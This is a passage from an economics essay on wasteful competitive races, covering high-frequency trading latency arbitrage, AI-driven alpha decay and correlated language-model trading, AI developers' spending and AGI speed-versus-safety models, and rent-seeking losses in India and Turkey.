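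The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one firm always comes first, even if every firm has identical equipment. If the market maker is one of five equally fast firms, it has only a one-in-five chance of cancelling its quote in time. If all five double their speed, that chance stays the same.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, 2015) measured how long such openings lasted between the futures and the fund. The median fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The profit per opening stayed about the same, as Romero (*The Need for (Trading) Speed*, 2015) also reports. A trader who needed 20 milliseconds was fast enough to catch the typical opening in 2005 but too slow in 2011.

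This is what one would expect in a contest with a fixed prize. The profit depends on how far the price jumps before anyone can react, and faster computers don't change how much the news moves the price. Better technology raised the speed a trader needed to win but didn't increase the prize.

Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Suppose being among the fastest costs a firm $15 million a year, and the fastest firms win equally often. Then five firms can break even. If the cost falls to $7.5 million, ten can break even, and if it rises to $25 million, three can. In each case the firms together spend the whole $75 million.

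The constant profit shows that the prize did not shrink. It doesn't show that firms spent all of it, but some known investments were large. Romero mentions a privately built cable from 2010 that cost $300 million, or four years of profit from this trade, although firms could also use it to compete for other prizes.

Economic announcements produce a similar pattern. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) found that the prices of the same two products responded to surprising news within five milliseconds. Prices reacted faster over the years, but profits did not grow. Profits per announcement were roughly $19,000 for the fund and $50,000 for the futures.

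### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts, so they leave out the losers of a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) captured the failed attempts by using about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The messages covered 43 trading days in 2015 and the 350 largest listed companies. The researchers counted a race when at least two traders went for the same offer at almost the same moment and some succeeded while others failed.

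For the 100 largest companies, they found:

- Each company's shares had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute.
- The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres.
- Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.
- The average race was worth only about £2.

Six firms won 82 percent of the races. Slower firms had made most of the offers that the winners took, so much of the money went from slower market makers to the fastest traders. Luck played a small part, since about 4 percent of the time the winner's message reached the exchange after the first loser's but happened to be processed sooner.

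Market makers recover their losses by widening their spreads, so other investors pay. Race profits came to £53 for every £1 million of trading outside races. The spread on that trading cost investors a little over £300 per £1 million, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would make trading 17 percent cheaper. They estimate the total at stake to be about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

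These estimates depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

| Time allowed | Share of volume in races | Implied fall in trading costs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds on average) | 21% | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% |

The corresponding range for the world's stock markets is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. Longer windows include more races between firms with unequal technology, but probably also more coincidences.

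The $5 billion figure estimates the prize, not the waste. Because six firms win most races, they may keep some of the prize as profit. Part of what firms spend on speed is also a transfer, such as the fees they pay exchanges for fast data and for space near the exchanges' computers, while spending on engineers and microwave towers uses up resources. But the estimate leaves out futures, bonds and currencies, so the prize across all markets is larger.

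### Did faster trading make markets cheaper?

Defenders of fast trading argue that it reduced the cost of trading for everyone. A market maker that updates its prices quickly loses less to other traders, so it can offer better prices. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) attributes a version of this argument to Jovanovic and Menkveld, who conclude that fast traders make more mutually beneficial trades possible. A buyer and a seller who arrive at different times can both deal with the market maker, which is more willing to trade if it can withdraw an outdated offer.

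Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, but point out that most of the fall in costs happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. The timing suggests that most of the benefit came from automation itself. An investor benefits from a market maker that updates its prices by computer, but gains very little when one computer beats another by five microseconds. The timing does not prove that later gains in speed were useless, since costs had less room to fall by then.

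There is some evidence that speed still helped market makers after that. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* found that orders following an announcement had become less informative about future prices. This would happen if market makers adjusted their prices directly in response to the news, instead of learning of it by losing money to faster traders. The London data show that this protection was far from complete in 2015.

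### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at a single price.

In the earlier example, several traders want the 1,000 shares on offer at $400.00. A trader who bids $400.01 would lose to one who bids $400.02, so competition pushes the price to about $400.05. The market maker gets a fair price even if it fails to cancel its offer. Speed also matters much less, because a five-microsecond lead helps only if the news arrives in the last five microseconds of the interval, which happens once in 20,000 times. Rivals bid money instead of spending it on the contest, as they did when the FCC moved from hearings to auctions.

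A milder remedy is a *speed bump*, a short delay before an order reaches the market. If the exchange delays every message equally, the same firm still comes first, so a speed bump protects market makers only if they can change their own offers without the delay. Aquilina and colleagues list five exchanges that proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, and note regulators have not reached a broad consensus on what to do about fast trading.

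The largest real test of batch auctions came when an exchange stopped using them. In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from holding an auction about every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, first reported that after the switch market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders, trading costs rose and fewer shares were on offer. In a later version, Indriawan and colleagues still found much larger losses of this kind, but reductions in other costs partly offset them. Trading volume rose, probably because of latency arbitrage.

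Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about the same switch. Comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong, it reported narrower spreads, more stable prices and more shares on offer under continuous trading. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has an interest in the answer. The timing also makes any comparison difficult. According to the Taipei Times (2020), a sell-off had cut the market's value by $340 billion in the two weeks before the switch, and the pandemic changed trading everywhere. And Taiwan's auctions had lasted about 50 times as long as the proposed tenth of a second, so investors had more to gain from ending the wait.

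European exchanges have run much faster auctions, lasting less than a second, alongside continuous trading. More trading moved to these auctions when regulators restricted "dark" trading, in which traders hide their orders. Zhang and Ibikunle (2021), in *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*, found that the auctions reduced market makers' losses to better-informed traders, as the theory predicts, but not by enough to make up for the damage that the restrictions did to the market.

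Batch auctions have not caught on, and one likely reason is that exchanges profit from the race for speed. a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, which introduces a talk by Budish, says that modern exchanges make their money from data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that ended the race would lose some of that income, so it has little reason to do so. *Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* calls for experiments to find out what academic research may be missing.

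### When AI traders crowd each other out

Traders also compete to find patterns that predict prices, such as some shares rising after good news. They call the extra return from such a pattern *alpha*. Unlike the prize in a speed race, alpha shrinks as more traders pursue it, because their trades remove the pattern.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model investment firms that choose between AI and human analysts. AI makes better predictions, but different firms' systems share some of the same errors because they learn from similar data. The more firms adopt AI, the faster a pattern loses its value. The time it takes to lose half is

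ln 2 / (θ + δ),

where θ is the monthly rate at which the pattern would fade anyway and δ is the extra rate due to AI trading. With θ = 0.012 and no AI, the half-life is 58 months. Meng and Chen put the current figure at 18 months, which requires a δ of about 0.027. They describe the 18 months as a result of the model, but their calibration works backwards from that number to δ, so it does not test the model.

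A simplified version of the adoption decision shows how firms can adopt too much. Suppose that AI costs a fund $4 million a year and raises its trading profit by $10 million, minus $100,000 for every fund that has adopted it:

| Funds that adopt | Extra profit for each | Net gain for each | Net gain for all adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $7 million | $3 million | $90 million |
| 60 | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
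| 70 | $3 million | −$1 million | −$70 million |

Adopters as a group do best when 30 funds adopt. A 31st fund would gain $2.9 million by adopting, but its adoption would cost the other 30 a total of $3 million. Funds therefore keep adopting until 60 have adopted and none of them gains. Each adopter makes the system less valuable to the next one, as in the upgrade game. Adoption can go further if managers worry about standing out. If each manager values following the crowd at $1 million, 70 funds adopt and their investors lose money.

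Traders' profits are a poor measure of what society gains, because some of those profits come at other traders' expense. Meng and Chen judge the outcome by how accurate prices are and how badly prices can go wrong in a crisis. Some AI adoption makes prices more accurate, but beyond a certain point the added risk of a crash outweighs the added accuracy. In their model's equilibrium, adoption goes past that point and the net alpha from AI is zero.

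Meng and Chen's model produces overinvestment because it assumes that managers fear for their careers if they don't use what their peers use, and that firms don't pay for the crash risk they create. If both effects are zero, the formula for excess adoption also gives zero. Meng and Chen prove that the equilibrium exists when career concerns are strong enough, but they don't show whether it can exist when those concerns are weaker.

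The claim that net gains are zero needs more support. Only the last firm to adopt has to break even. Since firms in the model have different costs, those that can run AI cheaply should still make a profit. The model also assumes that AI makes a pattern decay faster only if different systems make correlated predictions. But traders who found the same pattern by unrelated methods would also erode it by trading on it.

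The evidence comes mostly from simulations. Meng and Chen simulated investors' portfolios, fitted to the general features of real ones, and report that they became 42 percent more alike between 2013 and 2024. They also found that institutions mention AI in real filings over 50 times as often as in 2013, but these mentions are weak evidence of how much firms spend on AI or whether the spending pays off. A better test would compare returns after AI costs at funds that adopted AI early with those at funds that adopted it late.

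### When capable models make the same mistakes

AI traders could also do harm without spending too much. If many of them misread the news in the same way, they will push prices in the wrong direction. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, the price trend and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, and compared the rest. The more capable two models were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

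When traders' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out. With correlated errors, the variance of the average error among N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of one trader's error and ρ is the correlation between traders. The second part doesn't fall as N grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010. A hundred independent traders would have reduced the variance to about 0.0002, but a hundred of these would leave it at about 0.010.

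The link with capability is plausible but uncertain. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would. Weaker models may also be more erratic, which would make them look less alike even if they shared the same biases. Some of the shared behaviour could also be sensible, since good traders should respond similarly to analysts' views.

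Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when a larger share of the traders were language models. When every trader was a language model, the average error was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores higher on general tests but traded more cautiously.

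The result reversed when every model received commentary saying that the estimate it had been shown of the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market of only language models, the average error was then five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 42 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders moved the price towards the true value. But the commentary also included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate, so the models may have failed partly because they followed instructions. Each simulated market contained only one kind of language model, so these runs show that shared misinformation is dangerous, but not that the danger grows with capability.

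Correlated trading is a different problem from overinvestment. The traders in this simulation would have done the same damage if the models had cost nothing to run, and firms could waste billions on speed while prices stayed accurate. Meng and Chen's model combines the two problems by treating crash risk as one of the costs that firms ignore when they adopt AI. Ross and colleagues raise the same concern, since each firm prefers the most capable model even if the market would be safer with a mixture of models.

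The remedies also differ. Batch auctions would reduce the reward for speed, but if every trader believed the same false report, the auction would still settle on a wrong price. Meng and Chen suggest taxing firms whose orders move together too closely, which could encourage variety but would not stop a race to be first. Buying models from several developers may not provide that variety if capable models behave alike whoever makes them. Regulators could test for this by giving large firms' models the same misleading news and comparing the orders they place.

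## The race between AI developers

The companies that develop AI models are also in a race, and it costs far more than the traders' race for speed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Together they expect to put as much as $828 billion into data centres, chips and other equipment. The first four alone are spending nearly three times as much as two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Their plans also grew during the year, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, records:

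| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

In the third quarter, every one of the five except Microsoft spent more on such equipment than its operations brought in.

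The race between AI developers can be modeled simply as an all-pay auction, in which the entrants together spend the full value of the prize on average. Three years of spending at the 2026 rate would total about $2.5 trillion, so if the prize were worth that much, the companies together would gain nothing. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as an all-pay contest and conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part. Having few contestants would not prevent the waste, since two equal bidders are enough to cause it.

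The claim holds only if one company takes the whole prize, the prize stays the same size however hard the companies try, and the losers' work is useless. The last assumption is doubtful for most of the $828 billion. A company whose model falls behind can still rent its data centres to others, and several of these companies already run large rental businesses. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that third-quarter revenue more than doubled at Google's cloud business and grew 48 percent at Microsoft's, and that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Companies would be expected to raise their spending plans if they were trying to outdo each other, but also if they had more customers than they could serve.

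### When research races waste money

Economists worked out much of the theory of research races around 1980. Suppose a discovery is worth $100, and a laboratory can spend $30 for a 50 percent chance of making it. If one laboratory tries, society gains $20 on average. A second laboratory helps only when the first fails, so it raises the chance of a discovery from 50 to 75 percent. That increase is worth $25 on average, less than the $30 the second laboratory spends.

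The second laboratory will enter anyway. If both are equally likely to be first when both succeed, the second laboratory wins the $100 in 37.5 percent of cases, for an average profit of $7.50. Of its $37.50 in expected winnings, $12.50 would otherwise have gone to the first laboratory. Economists call this *business stealing*. Glenn Loury showed in 1979 that it can lead each firm to spend too much on research and too many firms to enter. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz added in 1980 that an industry can spend too much on research in total and still make too little progress, because its firms pay separately for the same results.

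Research can also help people who don't pay for it. The second laboratory may publish a method that others use, or its staff may take what they learned to another employer. If these *spillovers* are worth more than $5, society gains from the laboratory's entry. Society also gains if customers get enough of the benefit. For example, if the discovery is worth $150 in total but its owner can collect only $100, the second laboratory spends $30 and adds $37.50 of value.

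Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects in a 2013 study of American companies. They used patents to find companies that worked on similar technology and sales data to find companies that competed for the same customers. A company tended to benefit from research by others with similar technology, while research by its product rivals lowered its market value. The benefit was larger than the harm. A dollar of research returned about 55 cents a year to society and 21 cents to the company that paid for it, which suggests that companies did too little research. But the data end in 2001, and AI developers are unusually close to one another in both the technology they work on and the customers they compete for.

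### How fast a model loses its value

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 358 model versions from 41 developers weekly from February 2024 to October 2026. Its sales data come from OpenRouter, a website where software developers can rent models from nearly every AI company and switch between them by changing one line of text.

The typical frontier version (one among the most capable tenth when it appeared) lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent after a year. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, reached 18 percent of paid revenue and fell below 1 percent a year after its launch. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took a tenth to a third, depending on the method. Price cuts had almost no effect.

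Zhang and colleagues explain the speed of the decline with a simple formula. A version that never changes loses share at the rate

θ(1 − s)g,

where θ is how strongly users respond to capability, s is the version's own share, and g is how fast its rivals improve. They estimate that a lead of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a version's share by about 15, which makes θ 2.74. The frontier moved by 1.03 standard deviations a year, and the average frontier version had a share of 1.6 percent. The formula then gives 2.78, which means that a version keeps only about 6 percent of its share after a year. This is within a tenth of the rate they measured by a separate method.

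The decline was fastest in programming, where a frontier version lost half its share in 9 weeks. In role-playing this took 29 weeks, and in translation the share did not decline. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably leave older models more slowly.

So far, these figures are evidence against a single winner. A leading version keeps its position for a few months, and in the first half of 2026 three developers each had more than 5 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue. Paid revenue on the site rose about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start, despite its much smaller share. If paid revenue on the site had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the version's earnings would have fallen by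 67 to 78 percent.

When a version of a model loses value, society has not necessarily lost anything. The old model still answers questions as well as it did at release. Its owner lost customers because they found something better, and those customers gained some of the value the owner lost.

The pace still makes it hard for any single version to pay for itself. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60 percent profit margin, a version must reach yearly sales of roughly three times its development cost within about a month of launch, or up to $3 billion for a version that cost $1 billion to train. But developers can make money because they build several versions from one base and carry data and methods over to the next. This carried-over capability loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year. That is fast for an investment but much slower than a single version loses value.

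### Do users gain enough to justify the race?

The best argument for the race is that it benefits users. On OpenRouter, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70 percent a year. At that rate, a task that cost $1,000 would cost about $90 two years later. Nearly all of the decline came from new models rather than price cuts on old ones, so users would have gained much less if developers had stopped releasing new models. By contrast, the traders in the race for speed got faster without increasing the prize they were competing for.

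To judge whether developers invest too much, Zhang and colleagues compare the profit a developer takes from its rivals by improving its model with the benefit to users that it can't charge for. Investment is excessive if the first amount is larger. Under their standard assumptions about pricing, the ratio of the two is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s),

where s is the developer's share of the market and s₀ is the share of free models and other alternatives. With three equal developers at 27 percent each and s₀ at 19 percent, the ratio is 0.74. This is also the proportion of the developer's new users who come from the other two developers. The rest come from the alternatives, so no rival developer loses profit when they switch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers invest too little and that an improvement is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer that makes it.

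This result depends heavily on the assumptions, under which the ratio can never exceed 1 if anyone uses the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues used observed profit margins and several estimates of how strongly users respond to prices, the ratio was between 0.15 and 0.89. But that calculation keeps the same model of how users choose and takes rivals' strategies as given. It also leaves out knowledge that spills over to other developers, which would strengthen the case for more investment, and harm to bystanders, which would weaken it.

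Another difficulty is that many users are also competing with each other. Like the firms in the upgrade game, they may pay for agents that leave them no better off once their rivals have them too. A study that infers benefits from what people buy would count those purchases as gains. How much this matters depends on what customers do with the models. About half of the use that OpenRouter classifies is programming. Much of that presumably produces something useful, but some of the software will itself be used to compete.

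### Speed against safety

Some people expect the race to end with a single prize, won by the first developer to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that this developer will dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that winning would allow a developer to dominate so completely. Leads have been short so far, but one could last longer if the leading system greatly speeds up its owner's research.

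A race for AGI could be harmful even if no money were wasted, because a developer in a hurry may build something dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, which they call "doom", but delays its arrival. They find that:

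- With more firms sharing the same total resources, more of those resources go into speed, and the risk of doom rises.
- Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.
- Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk of doom below the critical number of firms and raises it above that number.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that being first is worth $100 billion if nothing goes wrong, and that a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion, whichever firm causes it. The chance of a catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed, so a winner that put in 30 percent causes one 30 percent of the time. Firms discount future gains and losses by 10 percent a year. Their resources are either scarce, so that a firm working alone on nothing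 but speed would need 20 years on average to reach AGI, or ample, so that it would need 2. In equilibrium, the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives is:

| Number of firms | Scarce resources | Ample resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 28% | 31% |

With three firms, each breaks even on average. Its one-in-three chance of being first, combined with a 75 percent chance that nothing goes wrong, gives it an expected gain of $25 billion, and the 25 percent chance of a catastrophe costs it the same amount. With more than three firms, each is less likely to win but just as exposed to a catastrophe, so the arrival of AGI leaves the average firm worse off.

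The firms race anyway because staying out doesn't protect them. With ten firms and ample resources, each loses $22 billion on average. A firm that put nothing into speed would lose $28 billion, because the other nine would still race and could cause a catastrophe. If no firm raced, none would lose anything. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

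More resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. A firm that moves faster is more likely to beat its rivals, and it also brings AGI closer for everyone. This second effect matters less when resources are ample, because AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does. With two firms, an earlier arrival is good for both, so ample resources weaken one reason to hurry, and the firms shift resources to safety. With ten firms, an earlier arrival is bad for all of them, so ample resources weaken their reason to hold back, and the risk rises.

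The critical number in this version is 2 plus the value of winning divided by each firm's loss in a catastrophe. If firms expected to lose only $20 billion, the critical number would be seven instead of three. Nobody knows these amounts for real developers, so we can't tell whether the number of developers is above or below the critical number.

### Mergers, limits and promises

If the number of firms is the problem, mergers may help. Suppose ten firms, each needing 10 years to build AGI alone, merge into two with the same total resources. In the simplified version, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 29 to 22 percent, and the average wait for AGI grows from 3.4 to 4.5 years. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances.

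Limits on computing power are less reliable. They lower the risk when there are many firms but can raise it when there are few, because firms with less computing power may cut back on safety. In the UChicago Harris article, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The article also describes how a public project that puts safety first could lead private firms to be more careful.

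Firms could also commit to going slowly. If one firm does so convincingly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the simplified version with ten firms and ample resources, if all ten put only 3 percent of their resources into speed, each would gain $4 billion on average instead of losing $22 billion. But a firm that secretly raised its share to 21 percent would gain about $17 billion. As with the promise not to upgrade, someone must be able to detect and punish a breach. A rule that binds every firm lets each of them slow down without falling behind, which may explain why some AI companies call for regulation while investing billions in the race.

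Other models differ on how much the number of firms matters. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), two rivals are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make the race less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments. Because the results depend so much on each model's assumptions, the case for mergers is weaker than the simplified example suggests.

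Capability can also reduce the danger. Naudé and Dimitri describe a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which each team's score is its ability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. When ability matters more to the score, skipping precautions brings only a small advantage, so teams do it less.

Users would probably lose something if developers merged. Zhang and colleagues simulated developers deciding when to release new versions, and found that a cartel released them less often than competing developers did, and that even competing developers released them less often than would be best for society. The simulation leaves out catastrophes, though the case for mergers depends on avoiding them. Still, developers could be investing too little in total and spending too much of that investment on speed. To find out, outsiders would need to know how developers divide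 their spending, but according to Zhang and colleagues, no developer discloses even how much it spends on individual versions and how much on lasting capability.

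## What contest spending does to the welfare of a whole economy

A country could waste 90 percent of the value of every radio licence and hardly notice, because licences make up a tiny part of its income. For a whole economy, the loss depends on how much income people compete for as well as on how much of it they use up:

loss = income × contested share × dissipation rate.

The contested share is the part of income that goes to whoever wins a contest. If income is 100 and people compete for 10 of it, the loss is 5 at a dissipation rate of 0.5 and 9 at a rate of 0.9. If cheap agents also lead people to compete for 25 instead of 10, the loss is 22.5:

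| Contested income | Dissipation rate | Loss | Income left | Productivity gain needed to return to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 95 | None |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 91 | 4.4% |
| 25 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 22.6% |

The gains in the last column are larger than one might expect because people also compete for the same share of the new income. At 2 percent annual growth, the first gain takes about two years and the second about ten. All of these figures assume that contest spending is entirely a real cost, and they would be lower if part of it were a transfer.

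The contested share has more room to grow than the dissipation rate, which stays at or below 1 on average if contestants are rational. A lot of income is safe only because it isn't worth fighting over. In the lottery contest with r = 1, a second contestant enters only if a quarter of the prize exceeds the cost of entry. When entry costs $30, any prize below $120 has a single claimant. If an agent cuts that cost to $1, every prize above $4 can attract a second one. Parking fines, refunds and small insurance claims may fall between $4 and $120. Some of the new disputes would be useful because they would correct errors, as when a driver appeals a mistaken fine.

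### Why national accounts can hide the loss

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up spending by final buyers, including investment by firms. Whether contest spending lowers GDP depends on what people buy with it.

Suppose an economy makes consumer goods worth 100, and its firms then shift resources worth 9 into contests. If they build data centres to run bidding agents, statisticians count the data centres as investment, so GDP stays at 100 although consumers get goods worth only 91. If firms hire outside lawyers instead, the fees are an ordinary business cost and GDP falls to 91. The loss then appears in the statistics, but only as low productivity with no obvious cause. If households pay tutors to help their children beat other children in an exam, the fees count as consumption, so GDP stays at 100.

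The factories that Indian firms built to qualify for import licences are an example of the first kind. Krueger expected capacity under this system to grow while output stayed the same. In the national accounts, the country would seem to invest heavily and get little extra output.

Subtracting the wear on buildings and equipment would eventually reveal some of the loss, but most reports of economic growth use the gross figure. Statisticians also can't easily separate contest spending from the rest, because the same data centre can be used to run a drug-discovery model and to bid for advertising space. *Measuring The Deadweight Costs Of Dup And Rent Seeking Activities* (Varian, 1989) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to value the loss if economists follow its effects through every market, but statisticians would first have to separate out the spending.

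### Estimates for India and Turkey

Krueger avoided this problem in 1974 by estimating the value of the prizes instead of the spending. For India in 1964, the prizes were worth 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. Import licences made up 10.3 billion of that total. A government committee on corruption had reported that licences were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value, but Krueger used a more cautious 75 percent of the value of imports. Using 100 percent would have raised the total to about 9 percent of national income. Most of the rest came from goods with controlled prices or distribution, such as steel, cement and cars. Krueger left out investment licences because there was no sound way to value them.

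The Turkish estimate, for 1968, used actual prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of imports. These goods cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties and other charges, but sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a 50 percent markup to cover their costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million, about 2.6 times the goods' value at the border, to the licences. Applying that ratio to all imports, which were 6 percent of national income, made the licences worth about 15 percent of national income. The estimate depends heavily on the markup, and would fall to about 7.5 percent if wholesalers had needed 100 percent.

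To get from the value of the prizes to the loss, Krueger assumed that people keep joining a contest until it pays no better than other work. Suppose that farm workers earn $10 a day and that licences let 100 traders earn $30 each. People leave the farms to try for a licence until 300 of them share the traders' $3,000, which averages $10 each. The 200 without licences could have grown food worth $2,000. This equals the value of the licences, which give 100 traders an extra $20 each. (It slightly overstates the loss if each additional farm worker would have grown less than the last.)

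Krueger's estimates assume a dissipation rate of 1. She said that they measure the loss only "if one believes that there is competition for the rents", and that the strength of this competition was hard, perhaps impossible, to observe. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) uses the same approximation for 1980–81. It includes controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as foreign trade, and estimates the loss at 30 to 45 percent of national product.

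A dissipation rate of 0.5 would halve all of these losses. Tullock himself came to doubt complete dissipation because real lobbying is so cheap (the Tullock paradox). Hillman and Long describe two explanations he gave. One is that many privileges benefit a whole group, such as an industry, so each member is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. The other is that politicians in democracies have to hide the favours they grant. They can't just give bus drivers money, but they can pay them to drive nearly empty buses on routes that nobody needs. Hiding favours this way may discourage lobbying, but it wastes buses and drivers' time, so less contest spending does not always mean less waste.

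Later studies support these doubts. Del Rosal (2019), in *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs*, finds that studies on the question put dissipation far below 100 percent. But the evidence is thin. Laband and Sophocleus (1988) published what they called first estimates in *The social cost of rent-seeking*, and the journal's editor added a note saying that the approach had obvious weaknesses but he could think of nothing better. Melo and Neilson, who estimate rent seeking from the mix of industries in American metropolitan areas, still describe its measurement as under-studied.

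### Talent drawn into contests

Contests can also slow an economy's growth, a loss that the formula at the start of this section leaves out. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue in *The Allocation of Talent* that very able people choose work where they can use their ability on a large scale and keep most of what it earns. Depending on the country, that means either starting a company or joining a government or army that can take other people's wealth.

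In their model, rent seeking does three kinds of damage. It takes workers away from production. It also acts as a tax on profits, so some people who would have started firms take jobs instead. Finally, it may attract the ablest people, which does the most harm because everyone can use the best entrepreneur's improvements in the next period. Suppose the ablest person would have raised productivity by 3 percent a year but becomes a lobbyist, and the best remaining entrepreneur raises it by 2 percent. After 26 years, income is about 22 percent lower than it would have been. That is about as large as the largest loss in the table above, even if the lobbyist's own spending is negligible.

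Murphy and colleagues tested the idea by comparing countries' economic growth from 1970 to 1985 with what their college students were studying in 1970. Across 91 countries, those with a 10-percentage-point higher share of students in engineering grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. Those with a 10-point higher share in law grew 0.3 points a year slower, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In the 55 countries with at least 10,000 students, both differences were more than twice as large, but the one for law was still not statistically significant.

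When Murphy and colleagues controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and political instability, the link between law and slower growth became clearer in the 55 countries, while the link between engineering and growth disappeared in the full sample. They warn against reading these relationships as cause and effect, since countries with many engineering students also tended to invest more and send more children to school. The number of law students is also only a rough measure of rent seeking, because lawyers enforce the contracts that companies depend on.

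The argument applies differently to AI agents. A person who becomes a lobbyist can't also run a factory, but a firm can use one copy of a model to lobby and another to design products. Contests would therefore divert chips, electricity and engineers from other uses, but not the model's talent. If computing power is scarce, this could still slow research. If it is plentiful, agents might free some able people from contest work, unless those people move on to building better agents for the same contests.

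### When technology makes skill more valuable

In Kuhle's model of investment in skill, better technology can lower welfare even if nobody competes for a prize. A person with skill y earns

A × e^(cy),

where c is the level of technology and A is a baseline that does not depend on skill. Each extra point of skill raises pay by the same percentage, and better technology raises that percentage. If skill follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, average pay divided by median pay is e^(c²σ²/2). A higher c therefore raises average pay but also makes pay more unequal.

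Kuhle fits the model to American household incomes, using IQ as a stand-in for skill. Between 1975 and 2024, average income rose from $68,000 to $121,000 in 2024 dollars, while median income rose only from $58,000 to $83,000. The model matches these figures only if an extra IQ point raises pay by 3.8 percent in 1975 and 6.0 percent in 2024.

To judge welfare, imagine someone who will receive a randomly chosen household's income. With a risk aversion of φ, the guaranteed income that this person would consider just as good is

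median × (median / average)^(φ − 1).

| Risk aversion φ | Guaranteed equivalent, 1975 | Guaranteed equivalent, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the average matters) | $68,000 | $121,000 |
| 1 | $58,000 | $83,000 |
| 2 | $49,500 | $56,900 |
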